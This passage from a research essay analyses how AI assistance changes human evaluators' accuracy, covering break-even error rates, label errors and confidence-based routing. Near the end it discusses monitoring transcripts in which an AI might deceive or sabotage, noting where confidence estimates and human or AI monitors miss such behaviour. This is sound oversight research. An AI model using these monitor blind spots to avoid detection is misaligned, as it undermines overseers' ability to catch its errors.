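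Jain and colleagues avoided the mismatch by showing every rater the same output for a given sentence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. Raters then saw material from one run that had reached that verdict. The verdict's confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with it, and the 280 low-confidence sentences were those scoring 62% or less. On each of these sentences, 38% to 50% of the runs had reached the opposite verdict, so a rater shown a single random run would often have seen a different fact-check from the one in the experiment.

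Researchers could use this variation between runs. If each rater received the verdict from a fresh run, some would by chance see a right verdict and others a wrong one on the same sentence. Comparing these two groups would hold difficulty constant, as planted errors can in medicine, but the errors would be ones the assistant really makes. Adding a third group that works without the assistant would measure both the gain from right verdicts and the loss from wrong ones. This design wouldn't work for conversations, where the person's questions affect the answer, or for errors that the assistant repeats on every run.

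The strongest models still vary from run to run, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model passes a family on this measure only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

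If a model attempts each variant four times, it needs 16 correct answers in a row to pass a family. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently would pass only 61% of families (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. A stored answer would therefore describe the assistant well on most items but poorly on a small set of unstable ones. This complicates measuring conditional loss because an assistant that is rarely wrong may make most of its errors on those items. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for success within four attempts, the same five models scored 100%, which suggests that another run would have corrected many of their mistakes.

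The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas a rater's assistant often works only with text.

### When nobody has a trusted answer

Even when an assistant changes people's judgments, researchers can't always tell whether it improved them. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the four towards one opinion, or they may have agreed independently. Even if it did influence them, researchers can't call this over-reliance without knowing what rating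 the paper deserved.

Sandwiching, which tests non-experts on questions that experts can settle, is the most common way around the problem. Recchia and colleagues credit the proposal to Cotra (2021). The method leaves out questions on which experts are wrong or divided, and researchers can narrow the material further. Jain and colleagues judged single sentences rather than whole answers because good labels were easier to collect for sentences. They also discarded any sentence that any of the three trained raters thought needed no assessment. Their results cover short factual statements, and evaluators may perform quite differently on a long argument.

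Researchers can also score evaluators' judgments of a program or forecast later, once they know whether the program failed or the forecast came true, much as mammography researchers use two years of follow-up to rule out cancer. This method misses flaws that never become apparent. Researchers also learn little about the outputs that evaluators rejected, because they can't see what would have happened if the evaluators had accepted them.

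One of the two test sets used by McAleese and colleagues has a similar bias. It contains bugs that raters had already noticed during their ordinary work for ChatGPT. These bugs occurred naturally, but they are typically easier to spot than others because a person has already spotted them.

For the other test set, programmers added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and recorded what they had done. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average than the naturally occurring ones, and McAleese and colleagues consider this difference a key limitation.

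*Tampered ML* (2026) uses the same approach to test AI models as judges of machine-learning research. Each model compares two proposals that differ by a single inserted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their answers. The paper describes even these results as optimistic, because a real proposal can have several interacting weaknesses and has no clean copy to compare it with.

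Inserting a flaw also provides a trusted answer for only that part of the output. The rest may contain natural flaws that nobody recorded, so an evaluator who finds one could be marked down for a false alarm. Inserted flaws are therefore a good test of what evaluators miss but a poor test of their false alarms, unless someone checks every other flaw they report.

### Errors in the reference labels

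Experts may disagree even when they can judge a case. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level social scientists assessed 280 AI-assisted research outputs using a shared rubric. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If their verdicts had been yes-or-no and evenly split, and their mistakes independent, each expert would have been wrong about 9% of the time and a majority vote of the three about 2%. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study with far lower agreement, close to zero, among 28 people grading computing students' work with a shared rubric.

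When the assistant is usually right, even a small rate of labeling errors can greatly distort the split between its correct and incorrect cases. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which raters judge 1,000 chatbot answers with an assistant that is wrong on 100 of them. It assumes that labeling errors are random and that each answer is either acceptable or not.

| | No labels wrong | 5% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong |
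| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items that count as assistant-wrong | 100 | 140 | 180 |
| Of these, items where the assistant was really right | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Measured gain, if the true gain is 15 points and the true loss is 40 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Measured loss, if the true loss is 40 points | 40.0 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| Measured loss, if the true loss is zero | 0.0 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

With 5% of labels wrong, almost a third of the assistant-wrong group consists of cases where the assistant was right. On those 45 items, raters lose marks for following it to the true answer, so their real gain of 15 points looks like a loss of 15. The measured loss is therefore a mixture of the two effects:

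(95 × 40 + 45 × 15) / 140 = 32.0 points

The same mixing creates an apparent loss of 4.8 points even when the assistant does no harm. A small conditional loss for a highly accurate assistant could therefore come entirely from labeling errors.

The distortion is much smaller when the assistant is often wrong. Jain and colleagues do not give an error rate for their labels, but they checked some by hand and found them very accurate. Even if 5% of the labels were wrong at random, the assistant would have been right on about 9 of the 111 low-confidence sentences that count as assistant-wrong. The 16-point loss among raters who saw reasoning and verdicts would hardly change.

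Errors that the labelers share with the assistant are more dangerous, because they hide the harm the assistant does to raters' accuracy. If the labelers trusted the same misleading websites as the assistant on 30 of its 100 errors, those 30 items would move to the assistant-correct group, and raters misled by the assistant would be scored as correct. A 40-point loss in accuracy on those items would look like a 40-point gain, and the assistant's error rate would appear to be 7% instead of 10%.

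Labels that depend on the assistant carry the same risk. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Where CriticGPT identified a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT may have exposed many errors in the original labels, but it also selected the answers for review and may have persuaded some reviewers of problems that weren't there. The revised ratings could be better than the originals and still be a poor standard for scoring CriticGPT. *DeepSeekMath-V2* went further and used its verifier to label hard proofs automatically, without human annotation. This may work well for training, but those labels could not serve as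 an independent check on the same verifier.

### Do the results apply where there are no answers?

Sandwiching, delayed outcomes and inserted flaws all require a source of correct answers. The strongest objection to premise 4 is therefore that researchers can split results by whether the assistant was right only where oversight is least needed. A company that already has trusted answers to a set of questions doesn't need assisted evaluators to judge them. It needs evaluators for outputs without trusted answers, but it can't tell which of those the assistant got wrong.

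Separating the cases the assistant gets right from those it gets wrong shows how evaluators behave when it is wrong, such as whether they open the sources, notice contradictions or defer to it. They may behave similarly when no answer exists. If so, a company could use answerable questions to choose between kinds of assistance, even though it could never score the assistant on its real work.

This seems reasonable for ranking kinds of help but less so for estimating the size of the loss. The law students seemed to lose less than the fact-checking raters. If that is because court documents are easier to check than websites, losses will be larger on questions that nobody can settle. A more capable assistant may also be more persuasive when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI argued for an assigned answer that was correct half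 the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate.

Researchers could test the reply by holding back the answers to the hardest questions in a set. They would measure the loss on the easier questions, predict the loss on the harder ones, and only then pay experts to answer those. A more realistic test would use questions whose answers become known later. For example, mathematics students could judge AI-written proofs with an assistant's help before a formal proof checker determines whether they are valid.

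Both tests should compare several kinds of help and use the same evaluators. The reply would gain support if the kinds of help that misled people least on the easy questions also misled them least on the hard ones, and if the people who resisted wrong advice on one set tended to resist it on the other. If the loss grew steadily with difficulty, researchers could allow for that when they extrapolate. But if the ranking of the kinds of help reversed on the hard questions, a company that chose its assistant using answerable questions might pick the one that does the most harm in practice.

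## Break-even error rates

Premise 5 is that researchers know the assistant's error rate, and how harmful errors are, well enough to compute the error rate above which the assistant does more harm than good. The calculation is short but hard to apply, because someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and because evaluators may behave differently with a reliable assistant than with an unreliable one. This section considers only ordinary mistakes, not those an assistant makes on purpose.

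### The formula

Help changes headline accuracy by (1 − e)G − eL, where e is the assistant's error rate, G is the gain on the cases it gets right and L is the loss on the cases it gets wrong. At the break-even error rate, e*, the two terms are equal:

(1 − e\*)G = e\*L, so e\* = G/(G + L)

In the invented example of raters judging chatbot answers, G is 15 points and L is 40, so e\* is 15/55, or 27.3%. The assistant is wrong on 10% of the answers, so the raters are more accurate with it than without it.

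If G is positive and L is zero or negative, help raises accuracy at every error rate below 100%, so there is no break-even point. The formula still produces a number, but it has no meaning. For the two suggested answers that Xu and colleagues tested, measured accuracy rose even on the AI's errors, and the formula gives an impossible error rate of 144%.

The radiography figures from Rainey and colleagues, who recorded each participant's answers before and after the AI's feedback, give high break-even rates:

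- all participants: 13.4/(13.4 + 4.8) = 73.6%
- students: 13.0/(13.0 + 9.6) = 57.5%
- qualified radiographers: 14.7/(14.7 + 4.3) = 77.4%

A break-even error rate as high as 73.6% is evidence in favour of assistance. It means that the AI could be wrong on almost three-quarters of the examinations before its help lowered average accuracy, provided that people kept responding to it in the same way. The AI was wrong on 42.9%. A low break-even rate is worrying because only a very accurate assistant can keep its error rate below it.

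These rates are probably too high, because participants saw extra images before their final answer, which probably inflated the gain and hid part of the loss. Any improvement due to the extra images should be subtracted from G and added to L. The sum of G and L stays at 18.2, so each point moved lowers the break-even rate for all participants by 5.5 percentage points. If the extra images accounted for 5.6 points of improvement, the break-even rate would be 42.9%, equal to the AI's error rate, and the AI's feedback would have added nothing overall.

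One reason to suspect this is that 12 of the 21 examinations showed no pathology, so answering "no pathology" every time would have been right as often as the AI was. On the other hand, pooling all the individual decisions raises the break-even rate to about 90%. The loss was also not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with there being no break-even point.

### When some errors cost more

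So far every mistake has counted equally. If a mistake on an assistant-wrong case costs k times as much as one on an assistant-correct case, the loss has to be multiplied by k:

e\* = G/(G + kL)

With k = 10, the break-even rate in the invented example falls from 27.3% to 15/(15 + 400), or 3.6%. The assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so its help is now harmful, even though the raters' behaviour and overall accuracy are unchanged.

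People who disagree about k can still use the same results if researchers turn the formula around and report the cost ratio at which help stops paying:

k\* = (1 − e)G/(eL)

In the invented example, this ratio is 13.5/4, or about 3.4. A company that thinks mistakes on cases the assistant gets wrong are twice as bad as mistakes on cases it gets right should use the assistant, and a regulator that thinks they are ten times as bad should object to its use. The table applies both formulas to the experiments described earlier.

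| Evaluators and help | G | L | Break-even error rate | Assistant's error rate in the study | Cost ratio at which help stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 15 | 40 | 27.3% | 10% | 3.4 |
| Rainey and colleagues: all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 73.6% | 42.9% | 3.7 |
| Rainey and colleagues: students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 57.5% | 42.9% | 1.8 |
| Küper and colleagues: dermatologists | 3.1 | 7.1 | 30% | 21% | 1.7 |
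| Cusacovich and colleagues: family doctors (rough) | 18 | 18 | 49% | 36% | 1.7 |
| Jain and colleagues: reasoning and verdicts | 15 | 16 | 48% | 39.5% | 1.4 |
| Recchia and colleagues: conversation with GPT-3.5 (rough) | 27 | 17 | 61% | 25% | 4.8 |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 8.0 | −2.5 | None | 39.5% | None |
| Xu and colleagues: two suggested answers | 17.4 | −5.3 | None | 62.3% | None |

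In every row with a loss, the assistant's error rate was below the break-even rate, so the assistant helped on average. But the margin is small. In all the real experiments that found a loss, the assistant would stop being a net benefit if mistakes made when it was wrong did five times as much harm as other mistakes, and in four of the six rows twice as much harm would be enough. Several of these studies deliberately used an assistant that was wrong unusually often, so the margin would be larger in ordinary use if people behaved the same way.

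### Who sets the cost ratio

Costs normally belong to kinds of mistake, such as approving a harmful answer or rejecting a harmless one, and k has to be worked out from them. In the invented example, help adds 135 correct judgments where the assistant is right and removes 40 where it is wrong. Suppose that 15 of the 135 prevent a harmful answer from being approved and 120 prevent a harmless one from being rejected. Of the 40 new mistakes, suppose that 30 approve harmful answers and 10 reject harmless ones. If approving a harmful answer is 20 times as costly:

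- benefit of help: 15 × 20 + 120 = 420
- harm of help: 30 × 20 + 10 = 610

The average new mistake does 15.25 units of harm and the average prevented one would have done 3.11, so k is about 4.9, much less than 20. The break-even error rate is then 7.1%, and the assistant's help does more harm than good. A team would overestimate this harm if it set k = 20, and would miss it if it treated all mistakes as equally harmful. k is higher if the assistant tends to fail on the most dangerous cases.

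In medicine, the person judging the case often also weighs how bad each kind of error would be. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, model each radiologist as having a personal view of how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed disease, expressed as a ratio. The radiologist recommends treatment when the odds of disease are higher than that ratio. Two radiologists who agree about the probability of disease can therefore make different recommendations.

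Raters of AI outputs are in a weaker position to do this. A rater who checks one sentence usually doesn't know whether the developer will use the rating to train a model, decide on a release or only compile statistics. The developer knows, but it pays for the ratings and profits from the model, while a missed failure may harm users and other people. The developer could reasonably measure G, L and e and leave the choice of k to someone who answers to the affected people. If nobody can defend a particular value of k, the developer can still publish k\*.

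### Better than whom?

The break-even rate compares assisted evaluators with the same evaluators working alone, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to give people an assistant. Testing whether people improve on the assistant requires comparing assisted evaluators with the AI alone instead.

The table shows the difference for the 1,000 answers in the invented example. It gives the weighted total of mistakes under each arrangement, counting a mistake on an answer the assistant got right as 1.

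| Who decides | Mistakes where the assistant is right | Mistakes where it is wrong | Total cost if k = 1 | Total cost if k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters alone | 225 | 40 | 265 | 625 |
| Raters with the assistant | 90 | 80 | 170 | 890 |
| The assistant alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

When both kinds of error count equally, the raters do better with the assistant than without it, but the assistant does better still alone, because the raters catch 20 of its errors and wrongly reject 90 of its correct verdicts. The assistant alone is best when k is below 3.75, and the raters alone are best when k is above that, as at k = 10, so the assisted raters are never the best choice.

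This matters most on tasks where AI is much more accurate than people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results from a study in *Science* in which the company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. If physicians reached 60% with the system's help, they would gain 24 points over working without it but still be 23 points behind the system.

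The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Help that beats an unassisted generalist might not beat an unassisted specialist. The study was also a simulation, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients.

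Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely each disease was. Five experienced specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists moved their own estimates towards it, yet on average they did not become more accurate. A statistical combination of the AI's and radiologists' estimates was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so better use of the same information would have helped. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists use the AI, the best arrangement sends most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

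In AI oversight, relying on the AI alone is not always possible. An assistant that only finds quotations or lists possible flaws gives no verdict to adopt. If the assistant is also the model being overseen, accepting its verdict means having no oversight. A company may also keep people involved because it doubts that the assistant's measured accuracy will hold up on new kinds of output. But if a separate assistant gives verdicts and has a known error rate, a study that leaves out the assistant's accuracy on its own can make a poor use of people's time look like a success. For example, the participants who questioned GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues improved, but would have done even better by accepting its original guesses.

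### If people trust a better assistant more

The main objection to break-even rates is that G and L are not constants. People who learn that an assistant is nearly always right may stop checking it. L would then grow as e falls, and a break-even rate calculated from a study with an unreliable assistant would be too high for a reliable one.

Evaluators cannot lose more correct answers than they would have had alone, so L is never larger than their unassisted accuracy on the assistant-wrong cases, which is 60% in the invented example. Even if raters lost every one of those answers, the break-even rate would be 15/(15 + 60), or 20%, and an assistant with a 10% error rate would still help. If mistakes on those cases count ten times as much (k = 10), the worst-case break-even rate falls to 2.4%. The objection is therefore much more serious when mistakes on the assistant's errors count for more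 than other mistakes.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimated how strongly reliance depends on accuracy. The data came from three randomised experiments with 3,502 people recruited online, who predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a classifier's help. In Tajima's model, reliance is the probability of following the AI, and it rises by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the AI's accuracy. Tajima then adjusted reliance for nurses' experience and the complexity of the task, using values chosen from theory. The main version of the model counts a mistake only when a nurse follows wrong advice:

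error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

For novices on complex tasks, the AI must be right 89.4% of the time to keep errors below 10%, and 77.9% of the time to keep them below 20%. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the corresponding figures are 80.6% and 53.9%. The predicted error rate falls steadily as the AI improves, because the extra reliance is too small to outweigh the AI's greater accuracy. Tajima concludes that there is no "dangerous middle", a range of moderate accuracy in which errors peak.

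The evidence for this conclusion is thin. It comes from nine data points, none from nurses, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of accuracy on reliance runs from almost nothing (0.2 points per 10) to 2.3 points per 10. Most of the data also measure reliance by overall agreement with the classifier, which overstates the classifier's influence. Participants used the classifier only briefly, so the experiments provide little evidence about complacency that develops over months.

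Tajima's thresholds show how accurate an AI must be to meet a chosen target, regardless of how well the nurses do without it, so they are also not break-even rates. An AI that just meets the 20% target could make nurses worse if they are wrong only 10% of the time on their own.

A second version of the model makes a comparison with unassisted nurses possible. It assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is right with probability p, the nurse's accuracy when working alone. If R is reliance:

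assisted error rate = R(1 − AI accuracy) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

The unassisted error rate is 1 − p, so assistance helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the nurse. The break-even formula gives the same result, because in this model G = R(1 − p) and L = Rp, so R cancels out and e\* = 1 − p. Greater trust increases both the benefit of a good assistant and the harm of a bad one, but it doesn't change the break-even error rate.

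R cancels only because the model's nurses follow right and wrong advice equally often. In another variant, Tajima let nurses catch some wrong recommendations. When they followed wrong advice only half as often, the accuracy needed to keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 20% fell from 77.9% to 51.6%. Break-even rates are similarly sensitive to how often people follow wrong advice. In the invented example, raters who disagree with the assistant switch to its answer 60% of the time when it is right and 67% of the time when it is wrong. If they switched half as often when it was wrong as when it was right, the break-even rate would rise from 27.3% to 45.5%.

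Growing trust therefore lowers the break-even rate only if it raises L by a larger proportion than G. This could easily happen, since a person who stops checking can no longer tell good advice from bad, but a rise in overall agreement with the assistant is not evidence that it has happened.

### Recomputing the break-even rate

If L depends on the error rate, researchers cannot use a single value of L in the formula. They have to find the error rates at which (1 − e)G equals keL(e), where L(e) is the loss when evaluators have grown used to an assistant with error rate e.

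Suppose the loss in the invented example is 60 points when the assistant is almost never wrong, and shrinks by 2 points for each percentage point added to the assistant's error rate. The loss is then still 40 points at the original error rate of 10%. Let G stay at 15 and k be 3.

| Assistant's error rate | Loss (L) | Benefit where it is right: (1 − e)G | Harm where it is wrong: 3eL | Net effect |
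| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 14.25 | 7.5 | +6.75 |
| 10% | 40 | 13.5 | 12.0 | +1.5 |
| 12.5% | 35 | 13.125 | 13.125 | 0 |
| 15% | 30 | 12.75 | 13.5 | −0.75 |
| 20% | 20 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 10 | 11.25 | 7.5 | +3.75 |

There are now two break-even error rates, 12.5% and 20%. Assistance helps below the first, does harm between them, and helps again above the second, because raters are then wary enough to catch most of the errors. A constant loss of 40 points would have given a single break-even rate of 11.1%. Assistance could therefore be harmful only in a middle range of error rates, but this depends on assumptions that Tajima's data neither support nor rule out.

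The recovery above 20% is probably unrealistic. Raters who distrust the assistant would also reject some of its correct verdicts, so G should fall as well. If G and L fell by the same proportion, the two points would disappear and the break-even rate would return to 11.1%.

An experiment could settle which of these patterns holds. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to assistants with error rates of, say, 5%, 15% and 30%, let them work long enough to form expectations, and then give everyone the same test items with the same right and wrong verdicts. Differences in G and L between the groups would come from trust alone. Upgrading a real assistant changes more than trust, because the remaining errors may be on harder cases. Evaluators would get fewer of those right on their own, so wrong verdicts could turn fewer correct answers into errors.

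### When the evaluator already knows what the assistant knows

Shared evidence, as well as trust, may make a weak assistant harmful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, examine what happens when a person and an AI draw on some of the same evidence. A rater might read a misleading web page and then see a fact-check based on that page. If the rater takes the fact-check as independent confirmation, they count the page twice.

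In their model, the truth is an unknown number, and the world contains many equally informative clues about it. The person and the AI each see some of the clues and average them. The person knows how reliable each average is but assumes the two averages have no clues in common, a mistake called correlation neglect. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The model measures mistakes by squared error, so large mistakes count disproportionately more than small ones.

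If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, its help always improves the person's estimate, however weak the AI is. If more than half overlaps, help improves the estimate only when:

AI precision > (prior precision + human precision) × (2λ − 1)

Precision means how closely a source tracks the truth, and the prior is the belief anyone would hold before seeing clues. Suppose the prior and the person's clues are equally precise and λ is two-thirds. An AI with less than 0.67 times the person's precision makes the person's judgments worse. Between 0.67 and about 1.11 times, the assisted person does better than either the person or the AI alone. Above that, the AI alone does best, because the person double-counts the shared clues. If λ is over three-quarters, the assisted person is never the best choice.

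In Tajima's second model, any AI less accurate than the person does harm, because the nurses adopt the AI's whole answer at a fixed rate. In Amin and colleagues' model, a weak AI can still help, because the person gives it little weight and can still learn something from it. Real evaluators may not behave in either way. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated the AI's estimates as independent of their own but gave them too little weight.

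Nobody has yet measured the overlap in an oversight experiment, and it is unclear how the threshold would translate into an error rate on yes-or-no judgments. Under the model, two assistants with the same error rate can have different break-even rates. An assistant that finds documents the rater has not seen is more likely to help than one that summarises a page already on the rater's screen. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

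### Comparing whole policies

A more basic criticism of separating assistant-correct from assistant-wrong cases is that a rater looking at a verdict cannot tell which group the case belongs to. If the assistant is right in nine out of ten similar disagreements, the best policy is to follow it in all ten. The usual definition of over-reliance, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also gives, is any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation, so it includes the tenth case even though the rater's choice was reasonable.

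Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. An assisted group that does better than people alone but worse than the AI seems to rely on the AI too little. But researchers often find that most of the group's mistakes came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition calls over-reliance. The definition also treats all such mistakes alike, whether the person's own answer was far more likely to be right than the AI's or only about as likely.

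Guo and colleagues instead compare whole policies by expected payoff. Their baseline is the better of always using the person's own answer and always using the AI's. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers. The difference in expected payoff between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining people and AI could add. They call the part of people's shortfall from the benchmark that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom "reliance loss", and the part that comes from following it on the wrong cases "discrimination loss".

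Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, with no clear overall effect. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed, but found that this lowered performance very little and that nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have barely improved their performance, but helping them recognise its mistakes could have improved it a lot.

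In another experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that always following it beat nearly every assisted group, and even a rational decision-maker gained little from people's answers. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. Someone looking only at G and L could have missed this, because neither number includes the AI's own accuracy.

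Many cases appear only a few times in the data, so the benchmark's simulated decision-maker can seem to know in advance which answer will be right. This makes the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark, which groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

The two approaches agree on how to decide whether to introduce an assistant. The expression (1 − e)G − keL already compares the expected losses of two policies, one with help and one without. Neither approach would reject an assistant simply because L is positive, and both require an estimate of how people would have answered without help. They differ in their baseline because Guo and colleagues also require assisted people to outperform the AI alone.

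With separate estimates of G and L, a team can recalculate the average payoff if the next version of the assistant is wrong twice as often, or if a missed failure becomes more serious, as long as it checks whether evaluators' behaviour has changed too. An average payoff measured with one assistant is not enough for this calculation. The team can also make the same calculation for a smaller group of cases, such as those on which the assistant reports low confidence.

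## Deciding case by case when to show AI help

A team can apply the break-even error rate, e\*, to single cases as well as to an assistant as a whole, because an assistant is more likely to be wrong on some cases than on others. If the assistant's confidence accurately estimates its chance of being right, the rule is to show its help where the expected error rate is below e\*, and to withhold or change the help elsewhere. In the invented example of raters judging chatbot answers, e\* is 27.3%, so raters would see the assistant's verdict only where its confidence is above 72.7%. If mistakes on the assistant's errors do ten times as much harm, e\* is 3.6% and the confidence must be above 96.4%.

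The same reasoning can choose between two kinds of help. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the reasoning and verdicts changed raters' accuracy by about +15 points where the fact-checker was right and −16 where it was wrong, against +8.0 and +2.5 for search results with quotations. The reasoning and verdicts are therefore the better choice when

15(1 − e) − 16e > 8(1 − e) + 2.5e

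This holds when e is below about 27%, so raters would see the full fact-check when confidence is above about 73% and only the quotations when it is lower. The exact crossover is a guess, because the gains and losses were measured on low-confidence sentences and may differ elsewhere. But Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help worked better than quotations at higher confidence. Switching between kinds of help still did not improve final accuracy, probably because the fact-checker alone was more accurate than the raters on high-confidence sentences, whatever help they had.

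### Routing changes which cases people see

If the AI does better alone on cases where its confidence is high, a team can accept its answers there and send only the remaining cases to people. This is confidence-based routing, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization. It saves a lot of human time, but people then see the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong.

| | AI's error rate on all items | AI's error rate on low-confidence items |
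| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues: fact-checker | 12.3% | 39.5% |
| Xu and colleagues: GPT-5-mini | 31% | 62% |

An assistant can therefore be well below break-even overall and above it on the cases people see. Suppose that the assistant in the invented example is confident about 800 of the 1,000 answers and wrong on 30 of them. It is unsure about the other 200 and wrong on 70. If the gain and loss are 15 and 40 points in both groups, its help has these effects:

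| | Confident (800 answers) | Unsure (200 answers) | All 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant's error rate | 3.75% | 35% | 10% |
| Change in raters' accuracy with help | +12.9 points | −4.25 points | +9.5 points |

A study of all 1,000 answers would favour the assistant. But if the company then accepted the assistant's verdicts on the 800 answers and gave raters the same help with the other 200, that help would make the raters less accurate.

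The full fact-check comes close to doing this. Its break-even rate is about 48% when all mistakes count equally, which is above both of the fact-checker's error rates. If mistakes on the sentences the fact-checker gets wrong count twice as much, the break-even rate drops to 32%. The help would then be worth showing across all the sentences, but not on the ones that routing sends to people. Xu and colleagues measured no loss from the two suggested answers they tested, so routing does not create the same problem there.

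### How much routing improves accuracy

Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used a majority vote among the raters. This sent 280 of 1,918 sentences, or 15%, to people.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Unassisted raters, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unassisted raters | 89.3% |
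| Routing, with raters who saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Routing helped because people's accuracy fell less than the fact-checker's on the difficult sentences. On those 280 sentences, the majority vote of people without AI help was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6 percentage points over the whole set.

The fact-checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to raters. Routing automatically accepted its verdicts on the other 125, so better help for the raters could not have corrected those errors, which were more than half of the total.

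The further gain of 2.0 points from showing quotations is probably overstated. The raters who saw quotations worked later than the unassisted raters, and many had practised the task in earlier experiments, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge may have raised their accuracy. In the last wave, routing to practised, unassisted raters reached 90.3% even with fewer ratings per sentence, so practice could account for at least half of the gain.

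The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Routing beat the fact-checker alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the finding that routing helps does not depend on this choice, but the improvement might be smaller on new sentences.

Routing helped much less in Xu and colleagues' study. It raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers among 952 items. The study had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no benefit. A router that always chose correctly between the AI and the majority of people would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, because the majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items.

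Low confidence didn't identify those items. On the 122 low-confidence test items, the unassisted majority was right on 35.2% and GPT-5-mini on 37.7%. The AI had low confidence on questions that people also found hard, whereas Jain's raters were clearly better than the fact-checker on the sentences where its confidence was low. A routing rule therefore has to predict where people will do better than the AI, which depends on people's chance of error as well as the AI's.

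### Confidence on deception tasks

Confidence estimates were least useful on the tasks most like AI oversight. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of estimating GPT-5-mini's confidence. They scored each method by the probability that it gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.81 on 191 items from eight datasets, but every method scored about 0.5 on 306 transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

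Recalibration can't fix this. It could lower an overconfident 95% to a realistic 60%, but it leaves the items in nearly the same order, so it doesn't show which ones a person needs to check.

The result may be too pessimistic for single tasks, because it pools three datasets. The main cause of the low score was the SHADE-Arena transcripts of office work, on which GPT-5-mini was right only 59.4% of the time but remained highly confident. Yet when SHADE-Arena is plotted separately, the model's accuracy rises with its confidence. A router with its own threshold for each dataset might therefore get some information from the model's confidence that the pooled score hides. Xu and colleagues set one threshold for all three datasets because each had few items.

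Another option is to route cases by the kind of threat. On the SHADE-Arena transcripts, people tended to notice behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI detected small departures from instructions, such as incorrect payment amounts. They disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts, and because the question was yes or no, one of them was right each time. Their accuracies on the test items (42.2% and 57.8%) imply that always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have given an accuracy of about 80%.

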